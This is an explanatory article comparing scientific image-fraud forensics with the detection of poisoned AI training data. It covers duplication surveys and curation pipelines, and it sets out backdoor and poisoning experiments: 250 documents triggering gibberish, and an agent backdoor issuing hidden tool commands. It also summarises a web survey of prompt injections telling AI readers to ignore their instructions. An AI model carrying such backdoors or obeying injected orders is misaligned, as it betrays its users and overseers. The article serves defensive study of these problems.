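# What scientific image-fraud forensics can teach about detecting poisoned training data

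## What do image-fraud forensics and poisoned training data have in common?

Image-fraud forensics is the examination of figures in scientific papers for signs that someone has copied, altered or invented them. Journal editors, university officials and a loose community of volunteers have developed it over about two decades, mostly in biomedicine. In machine learning, data poisoning means placing material in a training corpus, the collection of text or images from which an AI model learns, in order to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Concern now centers on far larger targets, the public datasets gathered from the web, in which a few planted items may sit among millions or billions of ordinary ones.

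Investigators in both fields look for rare bad items that can pass for good ones, but two differences limit the comparison. Most problems with scientific images appear to be errors, whereas poisoning a dataset is always deliberate. Also, a fraudster usually wants a publication, while a poisoner wants to affect a model and need not care whether anyone reads the planted text.

### Why a picture counts as data

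In much of biology, the measurement is an image. The most familiar example is the western blot, a laboratory test for a particular protein. The researcher separates the proteins in each sample by size along parallel columns called lanes, then makes the protein of interest visible as a dark band. *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* explains that the size and darkness of certain bands in certain positions are the result of the experiment. These results are easy to fake because a forger only needs to add bands to a realistic background.

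Researchers turn these bands into numbers. Brookes (2025), in *Misconduct Detection*, describes a blot in which software measures one lane at about 9,595 units of protein and another at about 6,990. Pasting a copy of one band over the other would erase that difference. Microscope photographs are equally important as evidence but need less calculation. If a paper uses the same photograph to show both treated and untreated tissue, it has no evidence for the comparison.

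Plenty of editing is harmless. Journals generally let authors brighten or darken a whole image, provided that nothing visible in the original disappears. They object when an author adds, removes, moves or touches up a single feature. The fault that investigators have studied most is inappropriate image duplication: the same image, or part of it, presented as the result of different experiments, by mistake or on purpose. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, divided it into three categories:

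- Simple duplication: an identical panel appears twice. Often it is a "loading control", a band for a protein that every sample should contain in similar amounts.
- Duplication with repositioning: two pictures overlap, because someone has shifted, rotated or flipped one of them.
- Duplication with alteration: someone has copied individual lanes, bands or groups of cells, or has added or removed data points.

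They did not count loading controls that authors reused within one experiment, which is legitimate. They also excluded spliced lanes and tidied-up backgrounds. Some journals forbid both, but neither necessarily misrepresents the result.

Misconduct is narrower than manipulation. The US Office of Research Integrity (2024), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, defines fabrication as making up data, and falsification as manipulating materials or changing or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate. Honest error does not count, and a finding requires proof, on the balance of probabilities, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Publishers have a looser three-level scale from their trade association, STM, which takes account of how severe the anomaly is, whether it looks like error or intent, and how much it affects the paper's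 main conclusions (Science Editor, 2022).

### Who does the checking

The *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first journals to inspect all manuscripts for manipulated images before publication. Some publishers now use software to do this, and *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes its use at the American Society for Microbiology. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on* guide to image manipulation, the *Journal of Cell Biology* revokes acceptance when four editors agree that manipulation calls a paper's conclusions into question, without investigating the author's intent.

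A research integrity officer at the author's university handles that question. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity oversees the university's investigation but does not conduct its own. Brookes, a biologist who has searched for manipulated images since 2011, points out that these officers are often also deans, and may have a conflict of interest when the accused colleague brings in large grants.

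Outsiders do much of the work of finding image fraud. Volunteers check published papers and report problems to journals, universities and funders, or post them on PubPeer, a public website for concerns about published papers. Commenters there can use a real name, a pseudonym that the site assigns from the Latin names of species, or no name at all, in which case a moderator must approve the comment. The site handles hundreds of papers a week.

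### How a training corpus comes together

A language model is first pretrained on general data, which is by far the largest stage of its training, and then fine-tuned in smaller stages that shape its behaviour. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can try to poison pretraining data by putting content on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access to some part of the developer's own pipeline. Poisoned public datasets are therefore mainly a risk to pretraining.

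Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

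Raw crawls are mostly unfit for training, so developers turn them into a corpus through curation, which consists of extraction, filtering, duplicate removal and selection. Software first extracts the plain text from each page and drops menus and other boilerplate. Rule-based filters remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are an unsuitable length, or contain too much repetition or too many symbols. A language classifier then keeps pages that are probably English (those scoring above 0.65 in the pipeline that Graf and colleagues reproduced), and another scores quality against a threshold that varies with the topic. Duplicate removal may extend to near-duplicates, which are almost identical to another item. A page can pass all these steps without anyone learning who wrote it or why.

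Some datasets, including many image collections, are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files. These files may differ from the ones the publisher saw, because an address can change hands after the list is compiled. Graf and colleagues recount that researchers have already demonstrated attacks that exploit this.

### What a poisoner may want

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. NIST describes an early example from 2017, in which an image classifier misread any picture that carried a small patch. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a backdoored model keeps its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Routine testing is therefore unlikely to expose the backdoor.

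Belief poisoning needs no trigger. The planted content makes a model favour a claim, product or narrative whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues studied it with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus, checking whether a model rated statements in favour of one company as more likely than the same statements with the names swapped. This kind of poisoning is hard to catch by inspecting documents one at a time, because a planted comment praising an aircraft maker could match a sincere one word for word.

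Other poisoners want to degrade the model. NIST calls broad degradation availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, because standard performance measures fall. Narrower sabotage is harder to spot. Graf and colleagues give the example of a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense, so that users get no help on those topics. This kind of sabotage closely resembles a backdoor.

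### Four numbers for judging a detector

Suppose a journal has 1,000 papers, of which 40 contain an inappropriately duplicated image. The base rate, the share of all items that are bad, is 4%. A screening program flags 32 of the bad papers and 48 of the 960 good ones, for a total of 80.

- Recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags: 32 out of 40, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it flags: 48 out of 960, or 5%.
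- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad: 32 out of 80, or 40%.

Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, an editor who opens a flagged paper will thus find nothing wrong more often than not. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 4 of the 1,000 papers were bad, the same program would catch about 3 of them and still flag about 50 good ones, so its precision would fall to roughly 6%. Poisoned documents may be far rarer than that, since about 250 can be enough to implant a backdoor, according to earlier work cited by Graf and colleagues.

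### The two problems side by side

| | Figures in scientific papers | Public training corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Item inspected | A figure or panel, in a paper with named authors | A document or image, often by nobody in particular |
| Number of items | Bik and colleagues screened 20,621 papers by eye; the PubMed database listed more than 24 million articles in 2016 | Millions to billions |
| Offender's aim | Usually a publication | A change in a model's behaviour |
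| What confirms a case | Original data that contradict the figure; for misconduct, also proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness | Bad behaviour in a trained model that investigators can trace to particular training items |
| Cost of a false alarm | Harm to a named scientist, a long inquiry, legal risk for the accuser | One usable document lost, plus any time a reviewer spent on it |
| Who can demand original data | Editors, universities and government overseers | Usually nobody |

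Dataset maintainers have the advantage in the row on false alarms, because a mistaken accusation in science burdens everyone involved. The Office of Research Integrity estimates that recording and transcribing the interviews in an investigation takes a university 300 hours. Accusers run risks too. The blog where Brookes published his early findings closed because of legal threats, and he paid much of the cost of resolving them himself. He now recommends the wording of Elisabeth Bik, the best-known image investigator, who says that two images are more similar than chance would suggest and asks the authors to explain.

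A curator can delete a document on a hunch, because nobody's career suffers and ordinary filters already discard large numbers of harmless pages. Mistakenly deleting a whole dialect or subject would matter more. Missing a poisoned document is worse than deleting a harmless one, because removing the poison's effect from a finished model may require retraining it from scratch, as Graf and colleagues warn. It seems reasonable to infer that curators can act on much weaker evidence than a misconduct committee can.

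Poisoned training data is harder to confirm than image fraud. A single figure can be enough to prove fraud because the paper depends on it, whereas a poisoned document may look unremarkable until a model has trained on it along with others like it. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in a deployed model back to the training samples responsible, but it finds them only after the model has been compromised.

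### Error, fraud and poison

Much of the evidence that most image problems are errors comes from one journal. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues report that of 59 papers with duplicated images in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 41 were corrected, 5 were retracted and 13 led to no action. They concluded that most of the duplications arose while authors were preparing figures. Minor breaches are even more common. AMED, a Japanese research agency, cites an account from the *Journal of Cell Biology* in which about a quarter of accepted manuscripts had a figure that broke the journal's guidelines without affecting the interpretation of the data.

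"Most are errors" is a fair summary of image problems if it includes the minor breaches, but it is much less secure for the serious duplications. In their 2016 survey, Bik and colleagues judged that at least half of the problem papers had features suggestive of deliberate manipulation, though they had only the published images and could not establish intent. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, which concerns research on bleeding around the brain, treats such duplications as a sign of either deliberate manipulation or a complete failure to keep track of data. A correction shows that the authors could repair the figure, but it doesn't show that the original problem was an accident.

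Investigators can sometimes infer intent from the image itself. Brookes argues that a panel repeated within one figure looks like a copy-and-paste mistake, but a copy that has been flipped, resized and recoloured in another paper does not. Intent is harder to infer from text. The web is full of false claims, spam and advertising that people wrote with no thought of AI models, so a curator who finds a dubious page will rarely know whether it was meant to poison a model. But the curator's job is to protect the corpus, which does not require knowing the writer's intent.

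### What inspection can and cannot establish

Forensic examination can only "de-authenticate" an image, that is, show that it has discrepancies, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *"Forensic Images Samples" for the quick examination of scientific images*. Authenticating the image requires access to the original data. This principle applies to every method of examining an image. A repeated patch of background is good evidence that someone has interfered with a blot, but if the examiner finds no such patch, the blot may be genuine or carefully forged. Even a discrepancy amounts only to an allegation until someone compares the figure with the data behind it. The principle matters more now that wholly synthetic images made by AI can be indistinguishable from authentic ones, as the Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* acknowledges.

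This limit is tolerable in science because certain people have the power to ask for originals. Under the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* guidance, an editor can skip that step when the remedy is obvious, such as adding a line to show where an author spliced two lanes, but should request the original data if there is any possibility of fraud. Universities must secure the relevant laboratory records, if possible before or when they notify the accused. Under the Office of Research Integrity rule, a researcher's refusal to provide records they claim to have is evidence of misconduct.

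A curator may find a document that plainly does not belong, but, as with images, passing every filter probably does not prove a document clean. NIST cites a theoretical result that supports this: without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

The positive half is harder to transfer. A figure should come from an experiment with instrument files and notebooks, and that original data can vindicate it. A web comment usually has no such records behind it, and it can be poison even if a crawler copied it exactly. To vindicate such a document, a curator would have to know who put it there and why.

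## How common are duplicated images in scientific papers?

Estimates of the share of papers with duplicated images range from 0.6%, in an automated scan of 760,000 articles, to 40%, in a survey of one area of brain research. Both could be right, because the investigators looked for different faults in different papers with different tools. The usual starting point is the 3.8% that Bik and colleagues reported in 2016.

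### A survey by eye

Bik and colleagues searched the websites of 40 journals in microbiology and immunology, cancer biology and general biology for research papers containing the term "Western blot". This gave them 20,621 papers published between 1995 and 2014. Of these, 8,138 came from one very large journal, *PLoS One*, all published in 2013 and 2014. The other journals averaged about 320 papers each, and when a search returned more than 50 papers for a year, the team usually took only the first 40 to 50. They excluded papers that journals had already retracted and papers whose duplications the authors had already corrected, so the rate covers only problems that had not yet been dealt with.

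Elisabeth Bik looked at every paper herself, without forensic software. She compared the photographic images within each paper, along with plots from flow cytometry (a method of measuring cells one at a time), and ignored bar charts and line graphs. When something looked wrong, she adjusted the colours in her computer's ordinary image viewer. Her co-authors, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, then reviewed each suspect figure independently, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. They agreed on 90.4% of the papers she had flagged, which implies that about 80 of some 865 were excluded.

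That left 782 papers, or 3.8%. The team filed each one under the most serious category of duplication it contained:

- Simple duplication: 230 papers (29.4%).
- Duplication with repositioning: 356 papers (45.5%).
- Duplication with alteration: 196 papers (25.1%).

Bik and colleagues thought repositioning and alteration were somewhat more likely to be misconduct than simple duplication, because both take conscious effort. But poor record-keeping could lead someone to give two overlapping photographs of one specimen different labels.

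Requiring all three to agree protected the survey against false alarms but not against misses, because Casadevall and Fang saw only what Bik had flagged. The team acknowledged that they could not determine how many problem papers they had missed, so 3.8% is best read as a minimum for the faults they defined. The rate also covers only papers that mention western blots, though people often quote it more broadly. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* gives it as about 1 in 25 biomedical research papers, but that group includes papers without photographs, which cannot have this problem.

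The rate was below 2% from 1995 to 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed close to or above 4%. During this time, image-editing software was spreading and authors were taking over the preparation of figures from professional photographers, which created more opportunities for both error and fraud. But older figures often had lower resolution, which may have hidden duplications from Bik, so part of the rise may reflect easier detection. The rate also varied by journal, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*, with *PLoS One* near the middle at 4.3%.

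### Adding software

*A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (David, 2023) found inappropriate duplications in 115 of the 715 papers it checked, or 16%. David, an independent biologist, went through 1,540 articles in the journal to find the 715 with images he could check. He examined the images by eye and then ran them through Imagetwin, a commercial program that searches for duplicated images. He had missed 41 of the 115 papers when checking by eye.

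His recall by eye was therefore 64% at best, since the 115 cannot include papers that both he and the software missed. The manual search took him the best part of several months, according to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper*, a summary of a news report in *Nature*, whereas the software worked two to three times as fast and caught almost everything he had caught. (The summary puts his own tally at 63 papers, which does not fit the totals in his abstract; those imply 74.)

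The two searches don't establish that few duplications escaped both, because their failures may be related. A small or heavily altered copy is probably hard to detect both by eye and with software. Without a set of papers whose true status was already known, David could not measure the recall of either method.

The 16% figure may also be too high. In *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, a public review of the preprint, Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson objected that one person had both made the first search and judged the software's hits. They recommended two reviewers, with a third to break ties. They also wanted examples of false positives, and asked why David had compared some papers with others from the same research group while giving the rest less scrutiny. These objections cast more doubt on the 16% than on the comparison between methods. Even if David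 misjudged a few of the 41 extra papers, the software would still have found many that he had overlooked.

### Searching across papers

The 40% figure comes from René Aquarius, Kim Wever and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They set out to review animal experiments on early brain injury after bleeding around the brain, hoping to find treatments worth testing in patients. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet doctors still have no effective treatment. This seemed implausible, and several of the papers turned out to contain duplicated images, so the team dropped the original question and checked the whole collection. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that 243 of the 608 articles were problematic.

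They first checked a random sample of 80 articles by eye, but this was too slow, and people are poor at spotting an image that recurs in a different paper. So they ran all 608 articles through Imagetwin, which also compares each figure with a database of published images. The database grew from 50 million to 75 million images during the project. Because it might not have contained every article in the collection, the company also compared the 608 with one another. Aquarius and Wever reviewed the 250 suspect articles, and seven were left off the problem list. Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* describes one case where they changed their minds because the publisher had altered the figure. Editors of older papers sometimes replaced a label by pasting another part of the image over it.

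In 133 articles, at least one image overlapped with an image in another article. There were 102 articles with duplication within a single figure and 39 with duplication between figures, and some articles had more than one kind. Aquarius told Retraction Watch that sharing images between papers is typical of paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced or fabricated papers or authorship of them, though it also occurs when a group of authors reuses its own pictures. Some of the images also appeared with different labels in papers on epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and lung cancer.

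### Why the rates differ

In four sets of papers, it is possible to see roughly how far one choice by the investigators moved the result.

| Papers | Choice | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cancer journals | Exclude or include images that show the same experiment twice | 6.8% | 24.2% |
| Animal studies of depression | Divide by all papers, or only by those with images | About 10% | 19% |
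| *Toxicology Reports* | Search by eye, or by eye and with software | 10% | 16% |
| Animal studies of bleeding around the brain | Search within each paper, or also between papers | 24% at most | 39% |

Oksvold examined 120 papers from the cancer journals and reported duplicated images in 24.2% of them. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and reported 6.8%. They explain that many of Oksvold's cases showed the same experiment more than once, which they did not consider necessarily inappropriate because it doesn't change the results. The two teams did not examine exactly the same papers, so their different definitions of duplication may not explain the whole gap.

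A definition of image fraud can also be too broad to measure with an image search. In *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research*, 39 of 284 researchers (13.7%) admitted to having falsified a medical image in the previous five years. However, the form respondents reported most often was "cherry picking", or choosing an unrepresentative image to support a conclusion, which no duplicate detector would find. The survey also counts people over five years, so its percentage can't be compared with a share of papers.

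The rate of suspect images in the depression studies depends on which papers are counted. Berrío and Kalliokoski (2025), in *Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews*, had concerns about 19% of the studies that contained images, which is the relevant figure for judging how far to trust a published blot. Nature's *How papers with doctored images can affect scientific reviews* (2024) described the same work but gave a rate of about 10%, because it counted all of the more than 1,000 papers that the team had scanned. That lower figure is more useful for estimating how many papers in a field are affected.

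The choice of field can matter more than any of this. Aquarius and colleagues audited a literature that already looked wrong to them, so their 40% shouldn't be expected elsewhere. *Translational relevance of animal models available on brain arteriovenous malformations* (Keränen, Aquarius and colleagues, 2026) reviewed animal research on another disorder of the brain's blood vessels and found image problems in 2 of 43 articles, or just under 5%. Aquarius again did the checking with Imagetwin, and all the authors had to agree that an issue was serious. With so few articles, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, still far below 40%.

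Paper mills probably account for part of the difference. Aquarius and Wever think it likely that mills targeted research on bleeding around the brain from about 2014, according to The Transmitter's *Image integrity issues create new headache for subarachnoid hemorrhage research*. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that Aquarius had also found signs of duplication or manipulation in a quarter of some 900 articles in the journal *Bioengineered*. The journal's publisher acknowledged in a *Publisher note* (2025) that someone had compromised its editorial integrity between 2021 and 2022, and that a paper mill may have targeted it. Because the journal was compromised, its rate should not be averaged into an estimate for science as a whole.

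The rate also varies with where authors work, but location doesn't fully explain it. Of the 608 articles on bleeding around the brain, 453 had a corresponding author at a Chinese institution, and 213 of those (47%) were problematic. Of the other 155, 30 (19%) were problematic, still about five times Bik's overall rate. *On the prevalence of inappropriate image duplications in preclinical depression studies* (2024) found no such pattern, reporting that problem papers were not confined to any particular region.

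In the study of bleeding around the brain, 239 articles had image problems. Searching inside each paper would have exposed at most 145 of them, so at least 94, or 15% of the whole collection, came to light only because the team compared papers with one another. Bik's survey could not have caught such cases. They are not limited to one field, as *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, which examined retractions for image problems, also highlights duplication between articles.

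Part of the remaining variation comes from the tools. Aquarius and colleagues scanned their articles several times because Imagetwin kept improving, and they still found some duplications by eye that the program had missed. Other investigators had noticed that the same paper can pass when they upload the whole PDF and fail when they upload one high-resolution figure, or the other way round. No tool can detect that two photographs labelled as different animals show the same tissue if the photographs do not overlap.

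A program's raw output is not a prevalence estimate either. In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied research on RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, a field with an unusually high retraction rate. They identified a cluster of papers with very similar abstracts, most of them about a bone cancer, and took 325 that had not yet been retracted or criticised on PubPeer. A program called FigCheck flagged 124 of them (38.1%) for suspected duplication. That percentage is close to the 40% found by Aquarius and colleagues, but Lou and colleagues treat the flags only as indicators of possible duplication, and the cluster came from a part of the literature where problem papers were already concentrated.

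### Does screening explain the best journal's record?

Bik and colleagues took the 0.3% rate at the *Journal of Cell Biology* as a sign that its manuscript screening works. If they are right, the result supports checking material before admitting it to a collection. But the journals they compared differ in many ways besides screening.

Luck is not a good explanation for the 0.3% rate. No journal other than *PLoS One* contributed more than 1,070 papers, so 0.3% can represent at most three papers with duplications, and perhaps only one. But even one such paper would give a rate of 0.3% only if the journal had nearly 300 papers in the sample. At 4.4%, the average rate for the survey's last decade, about 13 of 300 papers would have duplications.

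Differences in the number of images per paper could explain some of the gap, since a paper with fewer images has fewer chances for a duplicate. Bik and colleagues did not count the figures in each journal's papers or the panels in each figure. But a cell biology journal is unlikely to publish so few photographs that this would account for a fortyfold difference from the worst journal.

Journal prestige is a more serious alternative explanation. Rates in the survey tended to fall as a journal's impact factor (the average number of citations its recent papers receive) rose, and authors may prepare their figures more carefully for a selective journal. However, the association was weak, and *On the prevalence of inappropriate image duplications in preclinical depression studies* found no tendency for problem papers to appear in lower-impact journals. Bik and colleagues also raised the possibility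 that authors with something to hide avoid journals known to check. Screening would then reduce the number of bad papers in one journal by sending them to others.

Grens reports in *Journal Cleans Up Image Archives* that *Molecular and Cellular Biology* had also analysed submissions for image manipulation for years. Yet when its editors went back through their archive, they found inappropriate duplications in 6.1% of papers, more than the average in Bik's survey. The journal had probably been looking for other problems, since Grens adds that it stepped up its search for duplications within papers only later. An editor who checks each image for retouching can miss that two unretouched images are the same.

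The journal then tried screening accepted manuscripts before publication, and in two months Bik and colleagues found image concerns in 12 out of 83. This is direct evidence that a check can stop problems from reaching print, whereas the comparison between journals is only indirect. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 24%, and "image concerns" may be a broader category than duplication. Screening for the right fault very probably lowers a journal's rate, but it is still unclear how much of the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s record it explains. A better test would compare papers from the same journal before and after screening began, using examiners who did not know the dates, and track where rejected manuscripts ended up.

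### What makes a prevalence estimate possible

These investigators disagreed, but they produced rates that others can check and dispute. Bik and colleagues specified what counted as inappropriate duplication and what did not, so they could explain most of the difference between their rate and Oksvold's.

They also had a known number of papers, selected by a stated rule. In a conference talk, Aquarius (2024) recommended systematic reviews as a framework because they give investigators a clearly defined number of publications to check. Without that number, a list of bad papers on PubPeer shows that a problem exists but not how common it is.

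Finally, independent examiners could look at the same figure and agree about it. Their agreement limits only false alarms, but Casadevall and Fang could also have addressed misses by taking the small extra step of examining a random sample of the papers that Bik had passed.

Curators of training data could easily sample the same way, by drawing documents at random from a corpus they already hold. But a poisoned document need not contain anything that examiners could recognise and agree on. Poisoned documents may also be too rare for a random sample to catch. Bik's sample of 20,621 papers included 782 with problems, but if one document in a million were poisoned, a random sample of the same size would have only about a 2% chance of containing any.

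## How much training data is poisoned, and how little is enough?

Nobody knows what share of training data is poisoned. No one appears to have surveyed a training corpus for poisoning the way Bik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals. Vectra AI, a security company with a commercial incentive to quote an alarming number, says in *Data poisoning* that it found no incidence figure in any analyst or survey source it checked.

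The available evidence comes from surveys of related material, a few known or suspected cases, and experiments on how little poisoned data is enough to affect a model.

### A survey of something similar

A prompt injection is text on a web page meant as an order to any AI system that reads it, such as to ignore its earlier instructions. It acts on a finished model, so it isn't data poisoning, but searching for either means finding a few odd documents among a billion ordinary ones. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release. They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of such orders.

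Many of the matches were false positives, because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Google's own scan of Common Crawl also flagged many research papers and security articles by mistake. Khodayari and colleagues had two reviewers check the matches, handling similar ones in groups, and the reviewers rejected more than half. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

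This figure is a minimum, since a phrase search finds only the wordings that someone thought to list. It also depends on whether one counts pages or hosts. The 9,676 pages sat on only 285 hosts, and one template accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts. Site operators made most of the injections, and they can put the same line on thousands of pages at once. Khodayari and colleagues consider the number of hosts more meaningful in those cases, but they find page counts useful when many independent users post on one platform.

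Repeating a scan can show a trend in malicious injections even if their true number is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google ran its scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Investigators cannot simply repeat this exercise for poison, because a poisoned document can be an ordinary-looking opinion. They can search for prompt injections because each one has to contain an instruction that a model can interpret.

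### Known and suspected cases

Some people say openly that they want to poison AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives website owners faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. The people behind it say on its website that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore leaves open how many sites will join and whether AI companies can easily filter out the code.

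A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can draw on pages the system has just looked up, so the incident does not show that anyone changed a trained model.

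In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network as a coordinated group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's domains, reports that the network produced over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, apparently to flood training data rather than reach human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of language models. Investigators reasonably infer this intent from the network's behavior, without an admission from its operators.

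DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in all of Common Crawl in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even the later count is only about one in 7.5 million of the archive's roughly 300 billion pages, and it doesn't show how many of those articles developers went on to use.

To look for effects on a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would produce the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, too early for a proper test of Pravda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine from the Russian state outlet RT. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its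 pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising any.

*TildeOpen LLM* also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false narratives in about a third of their responses. DFRLab points out that chatbots can pick up propaganda from web searches, so the audit doesn't prove that their training data was poisoned.

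Other counts are much larger, but one of them is probably too high. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against a list of 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024. But the matches go back to 2013, a decade before the network's English-language site began to grow, and two thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. *Pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia use the word in their names, so the matches probably include ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda.

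He also found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a curated dataset from Nvidia, and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He took this as a sign that subtle propaganda was getting past the filters. But if many of the matches came from real newspapers, the filters were working as intended.

Other material was never meant for AI models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with news scripted by the Chinese state and articles from a Communist Party study app. Of 189.5 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with these sources to count as a match. Among documents that mentioned party plenums, the share reached 24%, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*,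 the project's summary.

This most closely resembles the image surveys in form, because it has a known population, a stated rule and a rate that others can recompute. But it measures propaganda for Chinese readers, and calling that propaganda poison would require evidence that someone published it to change a model.

Malware in AI repositories is a different problem from data poisoning, because it attacks the computer that opens the file and the model may learn nothing from it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) mentions possible malware in files from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

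None of these cases shows that someone deliberately poisoned a public dataset and changed a trained model as a result. The closest is the 2016 manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but users influenced Tay by talking to it.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

An auditor has to search more thoroughly if a small amount of poison can do harm. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents constant.

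They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns). The standard dataset had 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, but the team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and the team trained every combination three times.

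The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but the attack did not work with 100.

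Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The poison was no less effective in the larger dataset, though its share was more than twenty times smaller.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. When they raised the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

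Anthropic, which took part in these experiments, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. It says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

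Later work suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in an AI agent during fine-tuning, so that a trigger made the agent issue a hidden command to one of its software tools. Over 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000.

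Pretraining can be even less favourable to the attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens produced a trigger that worked on only 1.4% of prompts after all the training stages, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 50,000 documents, the figure was 0.8%. It reached 20% when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, which works out to about 500,000 documents. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably not meaningful, but both are far below 20%.

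An auditor should therefore treat 250 poisoned documents as the smallest number that anyone has shown to work for an easy behaviour. A corpus with that many may still produce a sound model.

### Poison that needs no trigger

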